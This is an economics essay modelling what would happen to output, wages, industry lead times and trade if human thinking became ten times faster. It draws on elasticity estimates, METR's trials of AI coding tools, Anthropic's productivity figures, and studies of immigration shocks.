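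The time people have to adjust matters just as much. On the first morning, the baker works in a room designed for the old speed of thought. With time, the owner could buy smaller ovens, change the recipes or divide the work differently, and each change would make it easier to use more thinking per oven. León-Ledesma and Satchi (2018), in *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, showed that if firms face a cost when they change technology, σ is always higher in the long run than in the short run. Chirinko (2008), in *σ: The Long and Short of It*, favoured values between 0.40 and 0.60 and stressed that economists usually have short-run data but want the long-run number. For the first jump, we need the short-run number.

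The few direct comparisons agree with the theory. Oberfield and Raval followed individual plants over time and estimated an elasticity of 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. Their observations are five years apart, so even the 0.21 may reflect more adjustment than a firm could make in a few weeks. *Capital-labour substitution elasticities in New Zealand* (2012) tested 20 industries and found that fixed proportions (σ = 0) described the short run better, with some support for σ = 1 in the long run.

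Estimates of σ between capital and labour also include the flexibility firms gain by reassigning tasks between people and machines. Firms have no time to do that on the first morning, so σ must be lower than those estimates. This is part of Jones and Tonetti's case for using 0.3.

A central value of 0.3 for σ, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5, therefore seems reasonable for the first jump. With s at one third, output rises by 19%, or by between 11% and 43% across the range. These figures extrapolate beyond the evidence, since wages in neighbouring regions never differ by close to a factor of ten. The formula also assumes that σ stays the same throughout the change, and nobody has observed a change large enough to test this.

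Many economists would still start with σ = 1, because the Cobb–Douglas function is simple and they use it for almost everything else. Gechert and colleagues point out that nearly all central bank models assume it for convenience. The assumption does little harm for small changes. If people thought 10% faster, with all labour sped up, output in the example economy would rise by 5.9% at σ = 1 and by 5.6% at σ = 0.3. If they thought ten times faster, it would rise by 298% at σ = 1 and by 48% at σ = 0.3. The problem with σ = 1 is easier to see for a millionfold speedup, because the bakery would then produce about 4,000 times as much bread in the same ovens.

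### Whether pay falls

Solipsist claimed that real wages, meaning what people can buy with their pay, would fall in the slow-physics world. The number of workers doesn't change, so average pay depends only on how much output there is and what fraction of it labour receives:

new pay ÷ old pay = (labour's new share ÷ labour's old share) × (new output ÷ old output)

If σ = 0.5 and all labour speeds up, labour's term in the brackets drops from 0.6 to 0.06, while capital's stays at 0.4. Labour's share of income is therefore 0.06 ÷ 0.46, or 13%. Output is 2.17 times its old level, so workers' pay falls to (0.13 ÷ 0.6) × 2.17, or about 47% of its old level.

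Pay falls because thinking has become plentiful and ovens have not. Each baker does more work, but each unit of work adds less to output and therefore earns less. For a speed-up of any size m, the two effects combine as

new pay ÷ old pay = m^((σ−1)/σ) × (new output ÷ old output)^(1/σ)

A speed-up of 1% raises output by about s per cent. Substituting this into the formula gives a pay change of (σ − 1 + s)/σ per cent. A small speed-up therefore raises pay only if σ exceeds the capital share, 1 − s, which is 0.4 in the example economy.

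A large speed-up can lower pay even if σ passes this test. At σ = 0.5, a speed-up of 1% raises pay by 0.2%. Pay peaks at about 4% above its old level when people think 1.5 times as fast, then falls because capital's share of income has risen above 0.5. It is back to its old level at a speed of 2.25 and keeps falling after that. For a tenfold speed-up to raise pay, σ has to be above about 0.59.

| σ (with s = 0.6) | Labour's new share of income | Pay per calendar day, compared with before | Pay per subjective hour, compared with before |
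|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 398% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 41% | 219% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 47% | 4.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

Solipsist was measuring time as the people in the slow-physics world experience it, and by that measure the claim is correct in every row. Pay per subjective hour always falls unless thinking is a perfect substitute for equipment. But people still need to eat each calendar day, so pay per calendar day is a better guide to how well they live, and it can rise or fall.

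The 98% pay cut in the last row is hard to take literally, because employers with signed contracts couldn't make it overnight and many people would stop working for so little. Even so, if everyone halved their hours of thinking, output would fall by only about 1% at σ = 0.3.

If only desk-based thinking speeds up, then at σ = 0.5 and s = 1/3, pay for desk work falls to 20% of its old level, pay for physical work doubles, and average pay rises by 2%. Desk workers would have good reason to switch to physical work, but the first jump, by definition, ends before anyone does.

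Computers have already become abundant in a similar way. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, despite an enormous increase in computing power, as we would expect if σ is below 1. The evidence for labour is more disputed. Equitable Growth's *Is technological change key in the decline of U.S. labor share* describes the Harvard professor Lawrence's argument that recent US productivity growth has favoured workers' own productivity without raising their wages. A σ below 1 could explain this, though many other things affected wages in the same years.

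The income that workers lose goes to the owners of equipment. At σ = 0.5 with all labour sped up, each oven earns 4.7 times as much as before. Firms therefore have a strong reason to buy more ovens, and as they do, workers' pay recovers.

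## Finding which industries must wait for physical processes

The first jump of 19% is an average over the whole economy, and most industries would be well above or below it. A wheat farm would produce hardly any more than before, while a software firm could increase its output much more. The average also doesn't show how long projects take. A drug company whose scientists think ten times faster might start more projects each year but still need most of a decade to finish each one.

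Each industry therefore needs two estimates. Its *lead time* is the calendar time one product takes from start to finish, and its *throughput* is the amount it produces in a year.

### Working out the lead time

We can estimate a lead time by listing the steps from start to finish and noting how many calendar days each one takes and what it waits for. Some steps wait for people to think, read or decide. Others wait for materials, such as concrete that has to harden, for living things or machines, for people to work with their hands or speak, or for a period set by law to end.

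Let p be the share of the lead time that people spend thinking. Then

new lead time ÷ old lead time = (1−p) + p/10

and the whole process runs 1 ÷ [(1−p) + p/10] times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, with shares of time in place of shares of income. If p is 0.9, the process runs 5.3 times as fast. If p is 0.5, the figure is 1.8, and if p is 0.1, it is 1.1. Even at 0.9 the gain is barely half of the tenfold speed-up, because the tenth of the work that kept its old pace now takes up more than half of the time.

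The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, but they often overlap. Suppose a customer orders a wedding cake. She and the baker take three days to settle the design, while a supplier takes two days to deliver the ingredients. Sugar flowers then take four days to shape and dry, baking and cooling take a day, and icing by hand takes another. The order takes nine days, three of them spent thinking, so the formula predicts a new lead time of 6.3 days.

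The correct answer is eight days. The design now takes less than a third of a day, but the ingredients still take two days to arrive. The delivery used to finish before the design did, so it added no time, but now it delays the flowers. When steps overlap, the whole schedule has to be recalculated with the new durations.

Queues can change the answer in the other direction. Take the cashier who needs three minutes per customer, or 2 minutes 33 seconds once she thinks ten times faster. If customers arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula gives the average wait in the queue:

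wait = time per customer × u ÷ (1−u)

Here u is the share of the day the cashier is busy. If she is busy 90% of the time before the speed-up, customers wait 27 minutes on average. Afterwards she is busy 76.5% of the time, and they wait about eight minutes. Serving each customer in 15% less time cuts the wait by more than two thirds, so SteveG was closer to the truth about shop queues than the cashier's speed suggests. The gain disappears if customers also arrive faster.

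Legal waiting periods, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's 15-day notice rule, need to be marked separately from physical ones because people can change them, though not immediately. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that this rule may have helped delay a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine until almost a month after the trial results came out.

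### Why a slow product can still be plentiful

An advanced computer chip spends about three months in the factory. It is tempting to conclude that a factory can make only four batches a year, and that chips must therefore be scarce in a world of fast thinkers. But a factory starts new wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) every day without waiting for the earlier ones to finish. The relation between the two quantities is known as Little's law:

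goods in process = throughput × lead time

A long lead time makes production more expensive but does not limit how much can be produced. A factory that completes 10,000 wafers a week, each after 13 weeks, has 130,000 wafers in process. To complete 100,000 a week, it would need ten times the equipment and 1.3 million wafers in process, but each wafer could still take 13 weeks. The owner would have to pay for the extra equipment and stock, and new factories take time to build.

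Shortening the lead time does not necessarily raise throughput either. If faster decisions cut the lead time from 13 weeks to 12.4, the factory has about 6,000 fewer wafers in process, but it still completes 10,000 a week if its machines were already running day and night.

Faster thinking raises throughput when it lets people make more use of whatever is scarce. Suppose a factory's machines stand idle a tenth of the time while technicians diagnose faults. If the technicians took a tenth as long, output would rise by about 10% with the same machines. Liso's farmer has less to gain. He gets one wheat harvest a year, but its size depends on his land, the weather and what he puts into the soil. A second farmer with another field could harvest on the same day.

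The first jump depends on throughput. Lead time matters later, because it determines how soon a new product reaches buyers and how soon a firm learns from its mistakes.

### Six industries

The lead times in this table are typical round figures. The thinking shares are assumptions and include time spent waiting for someone to make a decision.

| Product | Lead time now | Thinking share (p) | Lead time afterwards | Times as fast |
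|---|---|---|---|---|
| New software feature | 20 working days | 0.70 | 7.4 working days | 2.7 |
| House | 12 months | 0.25 | 9.3 months | 1.3 |
| New drug | 11 years | 0.25 | 8.5 years | 1.3 |
| Container from Shanghai to Rotterdam | 40 days | 0.10 | 36.4 days | 1.1 |
| Batch of advanced chips | 13 weeks | 0.05 | 12.4 weeks | 1.05 |
| Winter wheat | 10 months | 0.03 | 9.7 months | 1.03 |

Errors in p matter much more at the top of the table than at the bottom. If the true share for wheat were 0.06, growing the crop would still be only 6% faster. If the share for software were 0.6 or 0.8 instead of 0.7, the speedup would be 2.2 or 3.6 times.

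*Wheat.* Farmers in the northern hemisphere sow winter wheat in autumn and harvest it the following summer. They could choose the variety and plan the spraying in a tenth of the time, but the plant needs the cold months before it will flower. Labour, including the farmer's own, is roughly a twentieth of the cost of growing grain on a large mechanised farm. Even if all of that labour were thinking, the formula for the first jump gives a rise in output of about 2% at σ = 0.3.

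*Chips.* A wafer goes through around a thousand steps, and machines carry out nearly all of them. People mostly decide what to do with wafers that fail an inspection, so each chip would take nearly as long to make as before. Designing a new chip would speed up more. Say it takes 24 months, with 15 months of thinking, five of computer simulation, and four of making and testing the first samples. Thinking ten times faster would cut this to 10.5 months, so new designs would arrive 2.3 times as fast. SteveG also pointed out that engineers test some components by running them for days or months to see whether they fail, and thinking faster would not make them fail sooner.

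*Sea freight.* The voyage from Shanghai to Rotterdam through the Suez Canal is about 10,500 nautical miles, or 27 days at 16 knots. Bookings, customs decisions and other paperwork might take four of the remaining 13 days. A ship can go faster, but the engine power it needs rises with roughly the cube of its speed. Going 10% faster takes about a third more power and burns about a fifth more fuel per voyage.

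*Houses.* An American house takes around nine months from breaking ground to completion, and the table adds three for design and permits. Architects and planning officers would save most of those three months. Builders would make fewer mistakes and settle disputes sooner, but they would still have to put up walls by hand and wait for plaster to dry. Work often stops because the electrician is busy elsewhere, and that delay would shrink only as much as the electrician's other jobs did.

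*Drugs.* The 11 years consist of three in the laboratory, seven in clinical trials and one in official review. The table assumes that thinking takes up 15 months of the laboratory work, nine months of the trials and nine months of the review. The US regulator's target for a standard review is ten months. If the regulator kept to that schedule and the review still took a full year, the drug would take 9.2 years instead of 8.5.

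Drug trials are slow because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients. Suppose a trial of a heart drug needs 300 heart attacks to show whether the drug prevents them. If 2% of patients have one each year, 5,000 patients produce 100 a year and the trial takes three years. A trial with 15,000 patients takes one year, not counting recruitment, but costs about three times as much. Enrolling more patients can therefore replace some of the waiting, just as adding machines can in a chip factory. But a one-year trial can't reveal a side effect that appears in the third year. *When AI builds itself*, which the AI company Anthropic published in June 2026, makes the same point about AI, that no amount of intelligence can reveal what a drug does over decades of use before those decades have passed.

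Estimating the lead time requires a diary of the project that records how long each step takes. Accounts report costs more often than time, but using cost shares instead can overstate the speedup. Suppose pay makes up 60% of what a company spends on developing a drug. Using that share as p makes the process 2.2 times as fast and cuts the lead time to 5.1 years, which is impossible because the trials alone contain more than six years of physical waiting. If pay is 95% of a software firm's costs, the formula gives 6.9 times as fast, but the other 5%, for computers and offices, doesn't account for the hours that staff spend typing, talking and waiting for tests to run. Cost shares belong in the estimate of throughput, where they show how much each input adds to output.

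### What happened when software firms got faster

Software is the only industry on the list where a similar speedup has already happened. AI tools have made writing code far faster, and the rest of the work has had to speed up to match.

Estimates of how much of software development is writing code vary widely. Dubach (2026), a technology blogger, puts it at 25 to 35%. If code took a tenth as long to write and nothing else changed, a finished product would arrive 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. In another post, Dubach cites Software.com data on 250,000 developers, in which the median developer spends 52 minutes a day coding, or about 11% of a 40-hour week. At that share, the product would arrive only 1.1 times as fast.

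The most careful early measurement found no gain. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

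Screen recordings help explain the result. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write instructions, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects so well that the AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues expected larger gains from newer tools or on less familiar code.

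METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%. By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed had held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

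METR therefore thinks that the true gain was probably larger. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this in the same data. TFD estimated a speed-up of 12% for tasks on which the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Most of the missing tasks were of that kind, but a difference of this size would not make a small gain large unless the missing tasks were also very unusual.

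The tools have improved greatly since those trials, and Anthropic's figures for 2026 are much higher. In the second quarter, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2024. Montoro (*Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, 2026) reported from the company's share prospectus in October that the daily volume per engineer had passed 45 times the 2024 level. The prospectus doesn't define what counts as a contribution, so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

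#### Lines of code are not finished products

Writing 45 times as much code probably did not produce 45 times as much software. Anthropic warns that its earlier figure of eight almost certainly overstates the true gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. In the first METR trial, developers using AI wrote 47% more lines of code for tasks of the same expected length, but took 19% longer to finish them. Their lines of code per hour rose by roughly 24%, while the number of tasks they finished per hour fell by 16%.

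METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated how much a researcher's total output rises when they produce eight times as much code. He assumed that people at Anthropic used to spend half of their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. With a Cobb–Douglas function, total output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.8. Other values of σ between code and the rest of the work hardly change the result, which is 2.75 at σ = 0.5 and 2.91 at σ = 2. It falls only slightly when σ is low because coding must then have become enormously faster to yield eight times as much code, and researchers can put the hours they save into other work.

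The estimate falls if the new code is worth less than the old. Kwa mentions that ten developers in the first METR trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by 1.8 to allow for this lowers the gain to about two. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that diagrams all the tasks in a project. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and he says others at METR disagree.

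His method works unusually well for a factor of eight but much less well for larger factors. Putting 45 into the same formulas gives a gain of 3.7 at σ = 0.5, 6.7 at σ = 1 and 12 at σ = 2. Although the newer figure is more impressive, it is much weaker evidence about how much the engineers get done.

Surveys give results similar to Kwa's. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of the work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. In March, the median estimate among 130 members of Anthropic's research teams was that they produced four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and the developers in the first METR trial were wrong even about the direction of the change.

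None of these numbers measures how much sooner a customer gets a finished product. Anthropic does describe individual jobs. In one, its model Claude found the cause of a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training runs and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where the company would normally expect two to three days. Companies naturally pick their successes for such examples. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) argues that firms should stop measuring success by the amount of generated code and track lead time and the number of defects instead.

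#### Where the work piled up

At Anthropic, new code piled up waiting for people to review it. The company calls code review its new bottleneck and cites Amdahl's law as the reason. Its staff also had far more ideas for projects and tools than they could pursue. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that each employee was writing more code, closing more sales and processing more contracts. But even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their AI agents produced. Many now spend time building tools to monitor the agents.

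The surplus also reached other companies. GitHub, the website where most of the world's developers store their code, received about a billion sets of changes in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate, and was struggling to add enough capacity.

These queues follow from the formula for the cashier. When work arrives faster and the person at the desk does not speed up, u approaches 1 and the wait grows without limit. If everyone thought ten times faster, review at software firms would not fall so far behind, because the reviewers would think faster too, although their eyes would still take time to move across the screen. The delays would move to typing, meetings, slow tests and customers who want to try a feature for a month before they pay for it. Because of these delays, the table gives software a thinking share of 0.7 rather than 0.95.

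### Do services keep up while farms and factories lag?

Solipsist predicted that manufacturing and agriculture would slow down greatly in the slow-physics world, and services much less. The claim about farming is largely right. Farms would produce about as much per calendar year as before, so they would lag only relative to the rest of the economy. The claim about manufacturing is right for goods already in production, such as a batch of chips, but too pessimistic about new goods, because designing them is mostly thinking.

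The claim about services is the weakest of the three. Statisticians count software as a service, but they also count sea freight, and a container ship gains almost nothing from faster thinking. Hairdressers, nurses and bus drivers work with their hands, and teachers, therapists and barristers can't talk any faster. If half of a one-hour lesson is speech and the other half is thinking, the lesson still takes 33 minutes. Services therefore span the whole range of speedups, from 1.1 to about 5, so we can't infer much about the size of the jump from knowing that they make up most of output.

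Differences between industries in thinking's share of income change the size of the first jump in output. If half of output comes from industries where thinking earns 60% of income, and half from industries where it earns a fifteenth, thinking still earns a third of income across the economy, as before. At σ = 0.3, output rises by 48% in the first group and 3% in the second.

The growth in total output then depends on how easily people can substitute one group's products for the other's. If people are equally happy with an extra dollar's worth of either at the old prices, total output rises by 25%, which is more than the 19% average calculated without accounting for the differences. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, it rises by 21%. If people need the products in fixed proportions, as a builder needs one set of plans for each house, the extra plans are useless and total output rises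 by only 3%.

Liso's pessimism fits the last case. It would apply to the whole economy only if people had almost no use for more software, advice or design without more food, freight and houses. Even then, it would apply only until architects with nothing left to draw moved to other jobs.

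## Moving workers and changing methods to suit fast labour

After the first jump, workers are still in the jobs that suited the old speed of thought. Architects finish the week's drawings by Monday afternoon, but builders put up houses no faster than before. Output would rise if some of the architects moved into building work.

If desk work and physical work paid the same before the speed-up, then at σ = 0.5 an hour of physical work after it adds ten times as much to output as an hour of desk work, and pays ten times as much. The pay gap shows how badly workers are divided between the two. Each desk worker who moves to physical work raises output and narrows the gap.

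In the example economy, desk-based thinking earns 0.33 of income, physical work 0.27 and capital 0.40. Suppose that all workers earned the same before the speed-up, which puts 56% of them at desks, and that desk workers are as good at physical work as the people already doing it. If a fraction m of the desk workers move, then at σ = 0.5

output = 1 ÷ [0.4 + 0.267/(1 + 1.25m) + 0.333/(10 × (1 − m))]

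The 1.25 is the economy's starting ratio of five desk workers to four physical workers. With m = 0, the formula gives the first jump of 1.43. Output peaks at 1.59 when 49% of desk workers have moved, and falls after that because too few people are left doing desk work.

| σ | First jump | After desk workers move | Gain from moving | Desk workers who move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 times | 1.59 times | 11% | 49% |
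| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.36 | 15% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 12% | 70% |

If σ were 1, nobody would need to move, because both kinds of work would keep their share of income and pay would rise equally for both.

Workers as a group don't benefit from the move. At σ = 0.5, average pay is 2% above its old level after the first jump but falls to 3% below it after the move, because the former desk workers now compete for the same machines. Machine owners receive slightly more than the whole gain from the move. Desk workers would still move, because each of them can earn far more that way.

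This calculation treats the economy as one big firm. In practice, workers can move to another industry, firms can change their methods, and countries can change what they buy from one another.

### From one industry to another

In 1955 the economist Tadeusz Rybczynski showed that when a country gains more of one input while prices and techniques stay the same, the industry that uses the input intensively grows by a larger percentage than the input did, and the other industry shrinks.

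Suppose that one unit of services takes 4 units of labour and 1 of capital, that one unit of manufactured goods takes 1 of labour and 4 of capital, and that the country has 100 of each input. If S is the output of services and M that of manufacturing, using everything requires

4S + M = labour

S + 4M = capital

The country makes 20 units each of services and manufactured goods. With 10% more labour, it makes 22.7 units of services and 19.3 of manufactured goods. Services grow by 13% and manufacturing shrinks by 3%, because the new service workers need some equipment, which can come only from manufacturing.

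Pay behaves differently here than in the first jump. If both products sell for $1 a unit, a unit of labour and a unit of capital each earn 20 cents for as long as the country makes both products. A person who supplies twice as much labour therefore earns twice as much. Wages would rise in this setting, whereas Solipsist expected them to fall.

The result does not hold when the change is large. At four times the labour, the country makes 100 units of services and no manufactured goods, and total output is 2.5 times as high as before. At ten times the labour, the two equations give 260 units of services and −40 of manufactured goods, a negative quantity that shows the equations no longer apply. The country would still make 100 units of services, 600 of its 1,000 units of labour would be idle, and further labour would be worth nothing.

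Gandal, Hanson and Slaughter (2002), in *Technology, Trade, and Adjustment to Immigration in Israel*, add that the country must be small enough for its extra exports not to affect world prices. Israel, with 0.2% of world output, nearly meets this condition, but the world as a whole doesn't, because it has nobody else to sell to.

### Prices and demand

If everyone on Earth thinks faster, every country has extra services to sell, so the price of those services falls. How much output can rise then depends on what people want to buy. The table uses the same two industries, with ten times the labour and the original amount of capital.

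| Buyers | Services | Manufactured goods | Total output compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take any amount at the old prices | 100 | 0 | 2.5 times |
| Spend half their money on each | 50 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| Want the two in equal numbers | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |

In the middle row, labour is so plentiful that only capital costs anything. Manufactured goods use four times as much capital as services, so they cost four times as much. Nearly four fifths of the labour is still idle, because neither industry can use more of it without more equipment. The change in total output is the geometric average of the changes in the two industries' output, which suits buyers who split their spending equally between goods and services.

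An industry can also sell more while employing fewer people. The *price elasticity of demand* is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose each worker in an industry produces five times as much and the price falls to a fifth of what it was. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy 2.2 times as much and the industry needs only 45% of its old staff. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 11 times as much and it needs 2.2 times the staff. Elasticity is probably low for bookkeeping, because a company needs only one set of accounts. It might be high for medical advice or computer games.

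Therefore, workers may well leave the work that has sped up most, as the architects do, and it is wrong to assume that they will move into it. Adding up the workers in all industries can reveal this error, because an estimate in which every industry is hiring includes more workers than there are.

### Trade between countries

In the simplest theory of trade, labour is the only input. Suppose that country A needs two hours to translate a page and four to sew a shirt, while country B needs six hours for either. For each page they translate, A's workers give up half a shirt they could have sewn in that time, while B's workers give up a whole shirt. A therefore sells translations and buys shirts.

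If everyone does everything ten times faster, country A needs 0.2 hours to translate a page and 0.4 to make a shirt, while country B needs 0.6 for either. A still gives up half a shirt for each page it translates, and B gives up a whole one. Both countries have ten times as much to exchange, but neither has any reason to change what it sells. Even if only translation speeds up, A gives up 0.05 shirts per page and B gives up 0.1, so A still sells translations.

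The pattern can reverse if one country speeds up alone. When only B's translators think faster, B gives up 0.1 shirts for each page it translates, while A gives up half a shirt, so B becomes the seller of translations. If B is small, it can also sell its extra output at close to the old world prices. That puts it in the top row of the table above, while a worldwide speed-up leads to one of the lower rows. Experience with a single fast country or firm would therefore make a worldwide speed-up look more profitable than it would be.

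Once capital is included, a uniform speed-up no longer affects all countries equally. If all labour speeds up and σ is 0.5, output rises to 3.1 times its old level in a rich country with twice as much capital per worker as the example economy, but to only 1.6 times in a poor country with half as much. The rich country's output per person rises from 1.75 times the poor country's to 3.3 times. Labour is now plentiful in both countries, so output depends mainly on capital, and the rich country has four times as much per worker.

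Prices would widen the gap further, because goods that need a lot of equipment or land would become expensive compared with goods that need thought. A country that sells software and buys wheat could end up poorer. If it writes three times as much software but the price relative to wheat falls to a quarter of what it was, its exports pay for 25% less wheat.

### Changing methods within an industry

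A worldwide speed-up lowers the price of services relative to manufactured goods, but it can't make a hand-kneaded loaf cheaper than an identical loaf from an automatic line. Lewis (2005), in *Immigration, Skill Mix, and the Choice of Technique*, used the fact that identical products sell for the same price to apply Rybczynski's reasoning to two ways of making one product.

The earlier numbers can describe two ways of making the same bread. Baking a unit by hand takes 4 units of labour and 1 of capital, while the automatic method takes 1 of labour and 4 of capital. As labour grows from 100 to 400 units, bakers switch from the automatic method to the hand method, and total output rises from 40 to 100. Customers get more of the same bread, so the gain doesn't depend on foreign buyers. Output still stops rising once labour has quadrupled, unless bakers know a method that uses even more labour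 for each piece of equipment.

Solipsist's suggestion of making goods with more workers and fewer machines is a change of this kind, but it would have to wait until the desk workers have moved. In the example economy at σ = 0.5, the first jump doubles both the pay for physical work and what a machine earns, so replacing machines with workers saves nothing. After the desk workers have moved, a machine earns 2.5 times its old amount, while an hour of work costs 3% less than it used to. Machine time is then 2.6 times as expensive relative to hand work as it was before, and kneading by hand becomes worthwhile.

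For desk tasks, faster thinking immediately changes how the cost of a worker compares with the cost of software. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and checks 10 invoices an hour, or $3 an invoice, so the firm uses a program that charges $1 an invoice. If faster thinking lets the clerk check 60 an hour, with typing now taking almost half the time, each invoice costs 50 cents at the same wage, and the firm saves money by giving the job back to the clerk.

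Repair is another way to use more thinking and less equipment. Suppose a broken mixer takes five hours to diagnose and one to fix. At $50 an hour the repair costs $300, so the owner buys a new mixer for $250. If faster thinking cuts the diagnosis to half an hour, the repair costs $75 and the owner keeps the old mixer. Closer supervision also helps, for example when someone plans the baking so that the oven never runs half empty.

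#### More shifts per machine

The largest change in method may be to run equipment for longer. A bakery that works 40 hours a week leaves its ovens idle for the other 128. Running the same ovens all week would give 168 ÷ 40, or 4.2, times as many oven hours.

Few industries could get near 4.2. Faster thinkers still sleep at night and work the same calendar hours, so extra shifts need extra workers. If 49% of desk workers took physical jobs, the physical workforce would grow to 1.6 times its size, enough to run a 40-hour plant for 64 hours with the same crew per shift. If every desk worker moved, the plant could run for 90 hours. It could run even longer if each crew watched more machines at once, but only where the work is mostly watching.

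Many plants also already run for much more than 40 hours a week. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), an online essay, uses US data on 398 industries to calculate how fast the country's equipment could reproduce itself if labour were free and nobody consumed anything. The rate is 0.61 a year with plants running as they do now. It rises to 0.85 if every plant has staff day and night but still stops for maintenance and cooling, and to 1.38 if no machine ever stops. The rise from 0.61 to 0.85 suggests that, with round-the-clock staffing, the same equipment could do roughly 1.4 times as much work.

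In the example economy at σ = 0.3, 1.4 times as many machine hours would raise output from 1.36 to 1.76 times its original level. Some of the extra output would go to replacing worn equipment. Buildings and pipelines weather at the same rate however much people use them, but machines with moving parts wear out roughly in proportion to what they produce. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that, with round-the-clock staffing, extra wear would reduce annual growth by up to 2.5 percentage points, which is small next to a growth rate of 85% but would matter more to an economy growing at 3%.

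Extra shifts are easy to count twice, because a higher σ already reflects firms finding ways to use more labour with each machine, including night shifts. We can either keep σ at 0.3 and add the machine hours, or raise σ to 0.5 to cover all changes in method, which gives 1.59 instead of 1.76, but not both. Going from a first jump of 1.19 to output of 1.59 is a reallocation gain of a third, which is a reasonable central figure. The gain is 15% if workers move but methods stay the same, and 48% if firms also manage the full set of extra shifts.

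### What happened when the supply of workers changed

Nobody has seen people speed up, but economists have studied how employers responded when the number of workers in a place changed suddenly.

Lewis studied factories in 143 American metropolitan areas, using surveys from 1988 and 1993. Each survey covered about 10,000 plants and recorded which of 17 automation technologies they used, such as robots and automatic inspection. Immigration had given some of the metropolitan areas many more workers without a high school diploma. Less automated areas might attract such workers, so Lewis used where immigrants from each part of the world lived in 1970 to predict where recent immigrants from there would settle.

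The typical worker's plant used six of the technologies. Plants used about half a technology fewer where there were ten more workers without a diploma for every hundred with a high school education. The difference remained between plants in the same narrow industry. Among 1,474 plants that appeared in both surveys, the effect was about twice as large, and it was not uncommon for plants to give up technologies they had already installed. *Immigration, Skill Mix, and Capital Skill Complementarity* (Lewis, 2011) reports that plants in high-immigration areas had planned similar automation to plants elsewhere but installed less machinery per unit of output. This is the best evidence that solipsist's easy gains exist, because more labour led firms to use fewer machines.

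Israel offers the most direct test of Rybczynski's theorem. Between late 1989 and 1996, 670,000 people arrived from the former Soviet Union, adding 14% to the labour force. They were better educated than the average Israeli, so the theorem predicts growth in industries that employ educated people. Gandal and colleagues examined employment in 19 industries between 1980 and 1996, separating changes due to some industries growing faster than others from changes due to new techniques within industries.

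The mix of industries shifted in the wrong direction, toward less educated workers. Construction, which employed the least educated workers, grew fastest because the immigrants needed homes, while government, which employed the most educated, shrank as a share of the economy. From 1989 to 1996, the share of workers who had not finished high school fell by 6.7 percentage points. Changes in the mix of industries alone would have raised it by 7.9 points, but changes in production methods lowered it by 14.6.

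Firms did not necessarily change their techniques to suit the new arrivals. About two thirds of the change in technique matched changes in the same American industries, which had no such wave of immigrants, and the pay advantage of educated Israelis rose instead of falling. Gandal and colleagues suggest that Israel may have been lucky that technology everywhere was moving towards educated workers, though they don't claim to show what caused what. Their results do show that local demand can outweigh the effect that the theorem predicts, even in a small trading country. About three quarters of Israel's output consisted of things that Israelis could not easily sell abroad.

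The theorem fit the evidence better in the West Bank. Zimring (2015) studied what happened when commuting from there into Israel nearly ended and many workers returned to their home districts. Districts that received more of them shifted further towards labour-intensive industries, and wages did not depend on how many had returned. In American cities, however, an earlier study by Lewis found that differences in the mix of industries absorbed at most a tenth of the differences in skills that immigration had caused. Together, the studies give more support to changes of method than to changes of industry.

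In the remaining two cases, the opposite happened and workers left. Until the end of 1964, almost half a million Mexicans a year did seasonal work on American farms under an agreement known as the bracero programme. The US government ended it to raise the wages of American farm workers. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had employed few or none. If farmers had changed nothing, wages should have risen by about 12% in a state where braceros had made up 30% of seasonal workers. Clemens and colleagues found no rise in wages or in the employment of Americans.

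When the braceros left, farmers bought machines or grew something else. A tomato harvester that roughly doubled what each worker could pick had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few Californian growers had used it. They now adopted it almost at once, while growers in Ohio, which had no braceros, did not. Production of asparagus, lettuce and other crops without a suitable machine mostly fell and stayed low.

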